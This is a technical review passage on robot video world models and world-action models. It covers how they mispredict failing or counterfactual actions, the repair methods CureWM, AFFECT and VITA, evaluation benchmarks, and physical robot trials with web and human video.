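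Yang and colleagues also assume that every altered action would fail, and did not execute them to check. Xu and colleagues executed the same six kinds of alteration, at several severities, in a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO-Goal. Of the 1,680 altered replays in their test set, 1,196 still succeeded. Their severities differed from MiraBench's, so this proportion can't be applied to MiraBench, but some of its "failing" actions might well succeed, and a model that correctly showed them succeeding would lose points.

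### Lower optimism is not enough

Xu and colleagues tested four released checkpoints from two model families. Cosmos Policy predicts a robot's actions, future images and a value that estimates success, while Ctrl-World generates video from robot commands. On LIBERO-Goal, the released Cosmos Policy gave successful actions an average value of 0.603 and failing actions 0.601. It rated 79 per cent of the failing actions above 0.5, the threshold for counting a prediction as optimistic.

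A model can lower that percentage by predicting failure for every action. On another set of tasks, LIBERO-10, Cosmos Policy gave optimistic values to only 2.5 per cent of failing actions, but it also gave more than 99 per cent of successful actions a value of 0.5 or less. Xu and colleagues therefore also report the gap between the average values of successful and failing actions, and the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful action receives a higher value than a randomly chosen failing one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

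The repair method, CureWM, alters successful demonstrations from a chosen moment onwards, executes each altered version and records whether the task succeeded. It then trains the released model further on the altered versions that failed, those that still succeeded and the original data. The network's design and training objective stay the same.

| Training data | Training steps | Optimism | Value of failing / successful actions | Gap |
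|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 17,500 | 79.5% | 0.602 / 0.605 | 0.003 |
| CureWM | 17,500 | 30.2% | 0.300 / 0.582 | 0.282 |
| 140 fresh failures of a robot policy | 7,500 | 66.9% | 0.545 / 0.559 | 0.014 |
| 140 failures of altered demonstrations | 7,500 | 46.9% | 0.463 / 0.587 | 0.124 |

CureWM halved the value of failing actions and hardly changed that of successful ones, and AUROC rose from 0.495 to 0.743. Executing the altered replays matters because it provides the correct labels. When the researchers labelled every altered replay a failure, including the 580 in the training set that had succeeded, the gap in value between successful and failing actions was only 0.103, and the value of successful actions fell to 0.147.

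The last two rows compare two sources of failures, with equal numbers of failures per task and the same 580 successful replays. Training on failures of the robot's own policy made the model predict worse outcomes for all actions, while training on altered demonstrations helped it distinguish good actions from bad. An altered demonstration starts the same way as a successful one, so the later actions must explain the different ending. This may be why altered demonstrations helped more, but the two sets also differed in the kinds and timing of failures.

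The 30.2 per cent comes from the best of four training runs; the four averaged 37.9 per cent. The repaired model in that run also wrongly predicted failure for 38 per cent of successful actions, up from 31. Only 53 of the 484 failing test actions came from demonstrations absent from the official training data, so the test gives little evidence about unfamiliar starting scenes.

The repair also worked for Ctrl-World on a real Franka arm moving a cup. Xu and colleagues scored each generated video by whether its final image was closer to the recorded success or the recorded failure. A baseline trained further on successful demonstrations wrongly predicted success for 27 of 30 failing actions, and the repaired model did so for 10. In one example where the gripper lets go of the cup, the model adapted to the scene without repair showed the gripper still holding it, while the repaired model showed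 the release.

### When different futures look alike

Sometimes an action's effect doesn't show in the image for several steps. A push behind a screen can leave the image unchanged but determine whether the robot can reach a hidden object later. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, call it "counterfactual collapse" when a model gives two action sequences nearly the same internal representation although their outcomes differ.

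They measure this with another AUROC, based on whether representations are further apart for pairs of action sequences with different outcomes than for pairs with the same outcome. Their remedy pulls together imagined futures with the same outcome and pushes apart those with different outcomes. The most useful training pairs were futures that looked alike but ended differently.

On a pushing task with hidden objects, the measure rose from 0.71 for the strongest existing method to 0.84, and planning success rose from 65.1 to 74.6 per cent. In a maze of similar-looking corridors, the measure rose from 0.70 to 0.86 and success from 67.3 to 78.9 per cent. In a simulated kitchen, the share of planning failures caused by an overvalued plan fell from 18.4 to 9.7 per cent. However, the outcome labels came from the simulator's hidden state, and ordinary video has no such labels. Zhou and Zhang trained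 every model from scratch, so it is unknown how badly collapse affects large pretrained video encoders.

### Measuring the response to a changed command

A model may correctly show a robot failing to grasp a cup but put the gripper on the wrong side of it, an error that a success-or-failure score would miss. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the path of the robot's hands instead. Its test, WorldEcho, has 1,750 action sequences for 50 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots. The sequences include the expert's original actions, the expert's actions transferred to a different starting scene, slightly changed versions of them, actions from a learned policy, and samples from the range of feasible movements.

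The simulator executes every sequence. An inverse dynamics model then extracts the hands' paths from the real and generated videos. Its average error on the real videos is 3.3 millimetres and 1.4 degrees. The score combines errors in position and rotation, and a video in which the arm blurs, breaks or disappears receives a fixed penalty.

Six models trained on expert demonstrations all did worse on other actions, with errors 0.022 to 0.048 metres higher. Training on a wider range of executed actions reduced the overall error of all six. DreamDojo's error fell from 0.031 to 0.024, and Motus's fell from 0.071 to 0.037.

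Chen and colleagues also trained their own model, WorldSync, on pairs of futures that start from the same observation but follow different actions, A and B. They add the loss

L = ‖(v_A − v_B) − (x_B − x_A)‖²

where x_A and x_B are the real futures in compressed form, and v_A and v_B are the network's outputs. Each output estimates the difference between the noise and the clean video. Both branches start from the same noise, which cancels in the subtraction and leaves the real futures in reverse order. A network that ignores the action has v_A = v_B, so it cannot reduce this loss.

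In a ten-task comparison, wider data lowered the error from 0.035 to 0.026. Adding the paired loss and another loss that makes the video features predict the robot's movement lowered it to 0.019. With the wider data, PSNR fell from 21.2 to 20.7 decibels, although the model followed commands better.

WorldEcho does not score what happens to the object, so it does not penalize a video in which the gripper follows the commanded path perfectly but the cup wrongly sticks to it. RLIR has a similar weakness because it rewards videos from which the actions can be recovered.

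Collecting such pairs requires returning to the same starting state, which is slow on a real robot. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) avoids resets with a method called Action Effect Matching, or AFFECT. A robot runs a policy trained on free play while the system adds random noise to each planned command and logs the noise. Because the noise doesn't depend on anything hidden in the scene, a consistent relation between the noise and later images over many recordings is an effect of the action.

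For a feature g of the noise, shifted so that its average is zero, and a feature φ of the video, AFFECT penalises the difference between

E[g · φ(real video)] and E[g · φ(generated video)]

In the simplest case, one unit of noise changes the feature by β in reality and by β̂ in the model, and the penalty is proportional to (β − β̂)². If pushing a centimetre further moves a cube 0.8 centimetres in reality but only 0.2 in the model, the penalty is proportional to 0.36. For a model that ignores the noise, β̂ is 0 and the figure rises to 0.64.

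A control experiment supports this explanation. Matching the videos to noise from other recordings worsened the Cosmos3 model's FVD from 284 to 460, while matching them to the correct noise improved it to 256.

### From better predictions to better decisions

A world model that separates success from failure does not necessarily help a robot choose actions. Across four LIBERO task sets, robots succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time with CureWM and 96.8 per cent with the baseline, which left little room for improvement. On RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, the repair that produced the largest value gap lowered success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, and at closing a double door from 30 to 23.

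Cosmos Policy both chooses actions and predicts their results, so training on failed replays may have taught it to copy bad actions. When Xu and colleagues stopped training it to predict the actions in failed replays, the number of successful attempts rose to 20 and 30, but the value gap shrank by more than half. Choosing the action with the highest predicted value from several proposals brought no statistically established benefit either.

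AFFECT gave a more encouraging result. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, choosing at random among proposals from five policy checkpoints succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time, choosing with DreamDojo 60.0 per cent, and choosing with an AFFECT-trained DreamDojo 68.3 per cent. Both models used the same proposals and the same video-scoring network. Here the world model only selected among actions, so improving its predictions could not damage the policy.

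Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, try to identify which of a model's decisions are safe to use. Their method, CURE, is unrelated to CureWM. It compares the planner's choice with each alternative action b:

certificate = predicted gain over b − ε · ‖α_b − α_π‖

The model's error on held-out recordings is ε. The weight α is how often a rule takes an action divided by how often the recorded actors took it. If the planner always takes an action that the actors took 1 per cent of the time, α is 100, so even a small model error can outweigh the predicted gain. CURE accepts a decision if the certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every alternative that the data cover adequately.

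In a simulated block-pushing task, CURE rated 22 per cent of decisions as trustworthy. Those decisions had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest, on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1. Selecting the same share of decisions by PSNR picked out worse ones, with an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

The right remedy depended on how often the recorded actors departed from their default action. When they did so 5 per cent of the time, giving rare actions more weight in training lowered regret from 0.25 to 0.17. At 0.5 per cent, reweighting had no effect in this task, but adding 300 new clips of executed actions lowered regret from 0.73 to 0.29.

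CURE assumes no hidden confounding, and the icy-road example shows how it can fail when that assumption is false. Early and late braking each make up half the data, and a perfectly fitted model has no error on held-out recordings. CURE would therefore accept late braking because its recorded success rate is 0.19 higher, although early braking is the better choice.

### Testing robot policies inside a world model

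Researchers test a policy inside a world model by running the two in a loop. The policy chooses an action based on a generated image, the model generates what happens next, and the loop repeats until a judge decides whether the task succeeded.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, built such a system, later called WorldGym, and used GPT-4o as the judge. In their comparison with a conventional simulator, it ranked policies in the right order. It underestimated success for actions like those in its training data and overestimated success for unfamiliar ones. The ranking can still be correct despite such errors, but an engineer deciding whether a policy is safe to deploy needs an accurate success rate, and a new policy is likely to take unfamiliar actions. The model reproduced arm movements well but still had difficulty with contact between robot and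 object.

Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), which announces a robot model, reports a correlation of 0.95 between policy results in the company's world model and in reality. It does not give the number of policies, tasks or trials behind that figure. A high correlation also does not show that the predicted success rates are accurate. If three policies succeed 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the time in reality but 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time in a world model, the correlation is still 1.

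For DreamDojo, correlations vary greatly from test to test. *Learning What Actions Change* found a correlation of 0.47 between DreamDojo's predictions and success rates on a real arm, rising to 0.79 with AFFECT. On a two-armed robot, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.49 with AFFECT. The success rates apparently came from 12 episodes per policy checkpoint and task, which gives each a standard error of up to 14 percentage points. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured a correlation of −0.31 in RoboTwin. The policies, tasks and further training all differed, so a correlation from one set-up is a poor guide to another.

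### Which failures occur, and when

A world model may reproduce a policy's success rate without reproducing the ways it fails. Zhang and colleagues ran the same policies in world models and in reference environments, and had experts label the type and stage of each failure. A planning failure means choosing the wrong object or order of steps, and an execution failure means carrying out a suitable step badly, such as dropping a cloth. The RoboTwin tests used 20 tasks and five policies, with 50 attempts for each combination. In the table, "simulator, run again" compares the simulator with itself.

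| Tested against the simulator | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failure stages | Average error in failure-type frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, run again | 0.94 | 0.90 | 6 points |
| DW05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 16 points |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 18 points |
| Ctrl-World | 0.17 | 0.10 | 17 points |
| DreamDojo | −0.31 | −0.12 | 22 points |

DW05 was the best of seven models at predicting which policies succeed more often, but it could barely predict which policies fail at which stage. Each correlation uses only five policies, three of which are versions of one policy trained on different amounts of data, so small differences between models mean little. The simulator's own results are consistent with each other, so chance alone doesn't explain the poor predictions.

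Errors of this kind could mislead an engineer about why a policy fails. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66 per cent of simulator attempts and while placing a block in 16 per cent. In DreamDojo, the rates were 6 and 46 per cent. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would work on placing when the main problem was grasping.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in the scene that make a policy fail. They selected 60 pairs of nearby conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points in the simulator, then remeasured the difference with new random seeds. The world models understated the change in 95.2 per cent of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees lowered the actual success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change,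 and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

The test partly favours understatement, because a model cannot overstate a drop of 100 points. But even the best model for each kind of change misjudged its size by 46 to 50 points on average, compared with at most 2 points when the simulator was rerun.

### Separating the causes

Missing action labels cannot explain most of these failures, because Cosmos Policy, Ctrl-World, the post-trained DreamDojo and the six models in WorldEcho all learned from robot recordings that included the commands. Perfect action labels for web video would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved, especially if the video also shows mostly successes.

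Three other causes are plausible, and they should produce different patterns of error.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Training data made of successes | Correct for common actions, wrong for rare or failing ones | Execute more varied actions |
| Weak conditioning on the action | Wrong even for actions that the data cover well | Change how the network receives the action, or the loss |
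| Hidden confounding | Correct when replaying an action, wrong when someone imposes the same action in the same visible scene | Assign actions at random, or record the hidden factor |

There is strong evidence that models do poorly on failing and counterfactual actions because their training data lacks variety. CureWM improved results by changing only the data, and extra training on the official data for the same number of steps did not help. In WorldEcho, more varied data helped six quite different models.

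Weak conditioning also matters. AFFECT improved on baselines trained on the same recordings, so the improvement must come from its extra loss. In Chen and colleagues' ten-task comparison, wider data lowered the error by 0.009, and the additional losses lowered it by another 0.007. DreamDojo's developers also improved its response to unusual actions without new data, by giving each part of the video only the commands for that part.

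Hidden confounding is harder to assess. CureWM and WorldEcho add actions that a program altered without regard to hidden facts. This could reduce confounding as well as widen coverage, so their gains could come from either or both. The AFFECT recordings could separate the two effects, because the play policy receives more information about the scene than the world model does, and the log contains both the planned command and the random noise. Suppose the robot pushes a centimetre further in the same visible scene, sometimes because the policy planned it and sometimes because of the noise. If the total command is the same but the outcomes differ systematically, the policy was probably acting on something missing from the world model's input.

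## Trials on real robots

Video models that wrongly show failing actions succeeding can still control robots well. Most robot systems built on video models generate one future in which the task succeeds and then try to bring it about, rather than using the model to compare actions.

### Following a predicted future

A world-action model is a robot policy built on a video model. According to NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, developers adapt a pretrained video or world model to predict how the scene changes and to output the corresponding actions. The main alternative, the vision-language-action model, is built on a network trained to produce text about images. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that vision-language-action models generalise well semantically but struggle with unfamiliar physical motions in new environments.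 They built DreamZero, an early world-action model, to address this.

In the simplest design, the video model receives a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the cup", and generates a short video in which the gripper closes around the cup. An action module, in effect an inverse dynamics model, compares the current image with the generated frames and outputs the motor commands that would produce that movement. The robot carries out the commands, takes a new picture and repeats the process. In many newer designs, the action module uses the video model's internal features, so the system doesn't have to finish generating the video.

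A simulator works in the other direction. With ℓ for the instruction and "~" for "drawn from", the two are:

World-action model: ô′ ~ p(o′ | h, ℓ), then a ~ p(a | h, ô′)

Simulator: ô′ ~ p(o′ | h, a)

A robot that reliably picks up cups using a world-action model is no evidence that its video model could predict a missed grasp. In the earlier cup example, a video model that always shows the cup rising is a bad simulator, because it shows the cup rising even when the gripper comes down three centimetres to the left. The same video is still useful in a world-action model, because it shows the result the robot should bring about, and the action module only has to find actions that produce it.

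In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that demonstrations that were enough to train a very good policy were not enough to train a good simulator. Their world-action model succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks. They also trained a separate forward dynamics model on demonstrations of these tasks. To test it, they ran 16 different action sequences from each of 160 simulator states and checked whether each predicted video was closer to the outcome of its own action sequence than to the other 15 outcomes. The forward model passed 21.1 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. Training on alternative actions instead of demonstrations raised this to 71.3 per cent, so most of the outcomes were visibly different.

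V-JEPA 2-AC's robot trials tested a model's predictions for actions that a planner proposed, but the trials below mostly test whether a robot completes its task. None of those run on physical robots compares the same policy with and without web video.

### What the physical trials compare

The largest of these trials, by number of task types, uses a two-armed robot called ALOHA. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Video Prediction Policy 2*, start from Wan 2.1, a web-trained video generator with 14 billion parameters, and train their model, VPP2, in three stages:

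1. The generator trains on clips of robots and people handling objects. Each clip covers one complete event and has a detailed caption that says which hand or gripper moves, how it moves and which object it handles.
2. The generator learns to predict a fixed length of time, eight seconds for robots, in a single step.
3. A smaller action network learns to turn the predictions into two seconds of motor commands. The whole system takes about 0.22 seconds to produce them.

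The researchers tested ten categories of task without training on them. VPP2 succeeded 58.5 per cent of the time, compared with 40.0 per cent for π0.5, a vision-language-action model, and 20.5 per cent for Fast-WAM, another world-action model. The trials used the ALOHA robot, which was in VPP2's training data, so "zero-shot" here means only that the tasks were new.

Guo and colleagues trained both comparison models, Fast-WAM and π0.5, on the same ALOHA data. The version of Fast-WAM they used was built on a 14-billion-parameter Wan generator trained on web video, so web video can't explain why VPP2 did almost three times as well as Fast-WAM. A web-trained generator also wasn't enough to beat π0.5, which succeeded twice as often as Fast-WAM. VPP2's advantage could come from the additional manipulation video, the captions, the training on complete events or the separate model that breaks instructions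 into steps, but the trial does not separate their effects.

A test of the generated videos suggests that training on the manipulation video was important. Before the first stage, Wan's videos followed the instruction in 4 per cent of 50 robot scenes and 32 per cent of 50 scenes with human hands. VPP2's followed it in 90 per cent of the robot scenes and 80 per cent of the human ones, according to an automatic evaluator based on GPT. A version trained on clips of fixed length instead of complete events reached 42 and 48 per cent, so how the researchers cut the video also mattered a lot.

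Predicting video can help a robot even when none of the video comes from the web. *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026) reports that adding a randomly initialized video-prediction branch to π0.5 raised success on a real ALOHA robot from 34 to 49 of 80 trials, with 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks. The policies with and without the branch used the same demonstrations and training budget. Some of a world-action model's advantage over other policies may therefore come from having to predict its own robot's video rather than from pretraining on web video.

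Some physical trials are too small to show much about what caused an improvement. An, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models*, tested their model, NAVA-WAM, on a single Franka arm, with three tabletop tasks and five trials of each. NAVA-WAM succeeded in 14 of 15 trials, DreamZero in 10 and π0.5 in 8. NAVA-WAM's entire lead over DreamZero came from one spatial instruction, to put a cube on the left side of a bowl, which NAVA-WAM carried out four times and the other two models never did. NAVA-WAM and DreamZero both succeeded in every trial of the remaining two tasks.

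OpenWAM's physical trials used two Franka arms and three harder tasks: toasting bread, completing the last layer of a small Rubik's cube and sorting cups by colour. Average success was 92.1 per cent when the model generated video before actions and 91.9 per cent when it generated both together. These rates are impressive for tasks that involve precise insertion and pushing. Both versions had the same video pretraining, so the trials show that the approach works but do not measure how much the pretraining contributed.

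### Web video, robot video and labels

Rhoda AI treats robot control as video generation, according to The Robot Report's *Rhoda AI exits stealth with $450M to train robots from video* (2026). To test whether web video helps such a system, one could pretrain networks of several sizes on web video and check whether those that predict video better also control a robot better.

A positive result could mean that knowledge from web video carries over to control, or only that bigger and better-trained networks learn a task from robot data more quickly. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would need to replace the web video with something else while keeping the network size and the robot data fixed.

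Better prediction doesn't always improve control. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) studies a policy whose action network takes a video model's features as input, and holds the demonstrations and the number of training updates fixed. Adapting the video model to the target tasks brought a large gain when training used many noise levels, but none when it used only the noise level at which the model would later run on the robot. The gain also disappeared when the researchers used the adapted weights only to initialise the action policy. This experiment is cleaner than a comparison of networks of different sizes, but it tests additional video from the target setting rather than web video.

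OpenWAM's best-known result also measures what robot video adds to web video. Its developers started from Wan2.2, a web-trained video generator with 5 billion parameters. When they trained it directly on LIBERO-Long demonstrations, the policy that generates video before actions succeeded 68.4 per cent of the time. When they first trained the generator on robot video without action labels, the policy succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time. This additional stage also changed the generator so that each part of a video depends only on earlier parts, so Yu and colleagues attribute the 29-point gain to the two changes together. Both versions started from a web-trained generator, so the comparison doesn't show how a model without web video would have done.

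The video in that stage differed greatly from ordinary web clips. Yu and colleagues list about 14,640 hours, of which 7,434 are synthetic and most of the rest show real robots. Only 221 hours come from Ego-Exo4D, a dataset with footage of people. Training took 14 days on 32 high-end GPUs.

An and colleagues measured how many labelled demonstrations such video can replace. Their method freezes the web-trained video network and trains only the action network. Together, the two networks must recover the clean next frame from the current frame and a noisy version of the next. The action network can reduce the error only by supplying useful information about what changes between the frames. This resembles latent-action learning, except that the information stays inside the policy instead of becoming a separate code.

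They compared this with two other ways of using action-free video. The video came from robot datasets and recordings of people's hands. The table gives success rates in randomised scenes in the RoboTwin simulator.

| Pretraining on action-free video | 10 demonstrations per task | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 67.6% | 69.7% |
| Visual features | 58.2% | 60.6% | 68.1% |
| Latent actions | 61.6% | 65.0% | 71.2% |
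| NAVA-WAM | 66.5% | 72.0% | 73.6% |

With 10 demonstrations per task, NAVA-WAM did nearly as well as the version without this pretraining did with 25. The benefit of pretraining shrank from 6.0 points to 3.9 as the number of demonstrations rose, as expected if video and labels can partly substitute for each other. The other two methods sometimes did worse than no pretraining. This is some of the best evidence that action-free video can reduce the need for action labels, although much of that video came from robots.

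Black Forest Labs' own announcement, *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), presents an open-weight world-action model with 7 billion parameters. The company pretrained the underlying model on video, images and audio, with a strong emphasis on video, then trained it on video and actions together before fine-tuning it for a particular robot. On RoboLab, a simulated benchmark, the model succeeded 42.2 per cent of the time, and a faster version succeeded 38.3 per cent of the time. Cosmos 3 Nano, a world-action model with 16 billion parameters, scored 36.8 per cent, and π0.5 scored 28.0 per cent.

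FLUX 3 Action outperforms a much larger model, which shows that larger models don't always do better, but the two also differ in data, design and fine-tuning. DreamZero, with 14 billion parameters, scores 25.7 per cent on the same leaderboard, slightly below π0.5, so building on a video model doesn't guarantee a better policy.

Runway describes Praxis-1 as an open-weight model that turns the company's video pretraining into control for real robots. To support the claim that this pretraining causes the robot's abilities, Runway would need to compare Praxis-1 with the same network trained on the same robot data without the video pretraining.

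### A million hours of human video

Dyna Robotics varied the amount of human video much more widely. Its world-action model, DYNA-2, trained on more than a million hours of first-person recordings, which the company calls "pure video instead of scarce action data". *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, by topicqueue, reports that the company trained separate versions of the model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours. It evaluated each version on 39 tasks for two-armed robots before giving it any robot data, and every score improved with more video.

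Those scores measure how closely the model's proposed actions match recorded ones, not whether a robot completes the task. In Dyna's fitted curve, the squared error in robot actions is proportional to D^−0.0713, where D is the number of hours of video, so a thousand times as much video reduces the error by about 39 per cent. The curve is also based on only four amounts of data, which is rather few for establishing a scaling law.

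"Pure video" also needs qualifying, because a network can't output robot movements before it has any robot data unless something in its training links images to motion. One of Dyna's experiments used 50,000 hours of action-labelled data. The results are evidence that human video works when combined with some record of movement, but they don't show that video alone would be enough.

Dyna also trained each version on robot data and tested it on a separate set of 14 tasks. The overall scores were 20, 28, 45 and 53 per cent. One task, turning a key in a lockbox, stayed at 0 per cent up to 100,000 hours, then jumped to 90 per cent at a million. If the overall score is a simple average, this task accounts for 6.4 points of the final 8-point rise, and the average for the other 13 tasks would have risen only from about 48 to 50 per cent. A sudden improvement on one hard task may be valuable, but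 a scaling law suggests steadier progress.

Even so, the design comes much closer to isolating the effect of human video than the comparisons between rival models do, because it varies the amount of human video and leaves robot video out of pretraining. All the recordings are first-person, though, so the results provide little evidence about video from the open web.

The way a model uses human video matters as well as the amount. In ordinary training, a model predicts later frames of the same clip and can rely on the appearance of the scene. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces WATCH, a method that gives the model one person's video and hand movements, along with the first frame of another person's video, and trains it to predict how the second person does the same task. WATCH needs hand-motion data and task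 labels, so it does not use raw action-free video.

When a simulated humanoid was prompted with a human demonstration, its success rate was 40.9 per cent without this human-video stage, 51.2 per cent with ordinary training on the human video and 68.3 per cent with WATCH. The robot data and the underlying video model were the same each time. Pairing videos of the same task at random gave only 38.8 per cent, so the movements in the two videos have to match.

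Park and colleagues also varied which parts of the human data the model used. On a simulated two-armed robot, the success rate was 59.6 per cent with neither video nor hand movements, 64.6 per cent with video only and 65.4 per cent with both. Most of the improvement there came from video, although pairing the clips still depended on motion data. On the humanoid, whose controls were closer to the human data, training on hand movements alone worked better than training on video alone.

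Park and colleagues also ran a physical trial, with ten attempts per setting on one humanoid. When the robot had to copy a person who used the other hand, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time with WATCH, 70 per cent with ordinary human-video training and 30 per cent with neither. For grasping a new toy, the figures were 40, 20 and 0 per cent. They sensibly treat these results as a check that the ranking from simulation holds on a real robot.

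Human video may work best alongside varied robot data. Physical Intelligence found that adding human data improved its policies more when the robot data used for pretraining was more diverse. When the task was sorting eggs by colour, more diverse pretraining eventually stopped helping the policy trained without human data. If this holds more widely, human video would reduce the need for robot recordings of each new task, but a large collection of robot data would still be needed.

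### Predicted futures that a robot cannot follow

Success on familiar tasks is a poor guide to performance on new ones. Guo and colleagues list Fast-WAM's success rate as 97.6 per cent on the standard LIBERO tasks but 9.4 per cent on a version that recombines familiar objects, layouts and goals. VPP2's rate fell from 98.8 to 63.9 per cent. On RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, VPP2 had the best overall score but succeeded in only 4.1 per cent of tests with unfamiliar task descriptions. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, succeeded in 31.0 per cent of those tests, although it did far worse than VPP2 on precise movements.

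A robot's failure could come from the predicted video or from the step that turns the video into actions. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, separate the two by keeping one inverse model fixed and changing the source of the video. Their inverse model, AoE, was trained on 9,637 hours of robot data. It describes a gripper's movement from the camera's view, using displacement in the image and change in depth, and standard geometry converts this into commands for a particular robot. AoE can therefore work in a new environment without relearning which direction is "left" in that environment's coordinates.

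The table gives success rates on simulated tasks that the video models had not trained on. The last two rows use VITA, an additional training loss.

| Source of the actions | LIBERO | RoboTwin, easy | RoboTwin, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded commands | 72.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| AoE, from recorded video | 57.0% | 65.3% | 60.7% |
| AoE, from Wan2.2's video | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| AoE, from Cosmos's video | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
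| AoE, from Wan2.2's video with VITA | 47.0% | 59.6% | 40.4% |
| AoE, from Cosmos's video with VITA | 51.7% | 57.7% | 36.4% |

AoE recovered usable actions from recorded video, so the near-total failure with generated video must be due mainly to flaws in the generated video. Zhao and colleagues found that the generators reproduced irrelevant background but drew flat-looking grippers with impossible finger positions. These errors affect few pixels but make the recovered movement unusable.

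VITA trains the video generator to avoid errors that would change the recovered action. If f is AoE's output, o the current frame, o′ the recorded next frame, ô′ the generated one and v the correct output according to the recorded action, the loss is the average of

‖f(o, ô′) − f(o, o′)‖² + ‖f(o, ô′) − v‖²

A gripper in the wrong place adds much more to this loss than a wall of the wrong colour, because the wall's colour hardly affects f. AoE stays fixed, so only better video from the generator can lower the loss.

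AoE helps train the video model and then infers actions from its output, so the video model might learn to encode information in details that only AoE can use. The successes are real because the simulator has to carry out the actions, but they don't prove that the video looks right. To check for this dependence, Zhao and colleagues also tried other inverse models on videos from the VITA-trained model.

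VITA also needs action labels. Adding it to LingBot-VA, a world-action model, raised success under changed conditions in LIBERO from 35.1 to 47.2 per cent. Most of that improvement came from the labels, since success reached 45.5 per cent with only the second term, which uses the recorded action, and 36.7 per cent with only the first, which compares the two videos.

AoE needs a lot of labelled robot data. When it was trained on about 500 hours, the actions it recovered from recorded video succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 per cent when it was trained on the largest dataset. When AoE supplied the training signals for VITA, LingBot-VA did worse than it did without VITA until AoE had between 3,500 and 5,000 hours of data. In Minecraft, the agents VPT trained by imitation hardly improved once the inverse model had 100 hours. An inverse model that must handle many robots,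 cameras and unfamiliar tasks evidently needs much more. Zhao and colleagues did not test a physical robot, and AoE performs poorly when the gripper stays out of view for long.

Even when the predicted video is good, the robot can also fail because of the inverse model. Yu and colleagues adapted their video predictor to four new simulated tasks but kept the inverse model frozen. When the inverse model was trained only on demonstrations of other tasks and received only the current situation and the predicted video, the robot succeeded 21.5 per cent of the time. Adding alternative actions to its training data, including ones that did not complete a task, raised the success rate to 84.0 per cent.

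A version that also received the instruction and earlier frames reached only 47.0 per cent with the same mixed data, perhaps because it had learned to associate instructions with habitual movements. The results show that more varied actions can matter more than more successful demonstrations, for inverse models as well as simulators. The video predictors came from policies that had trained on labelled examples of the new tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that video alone can teach a robot a new task.
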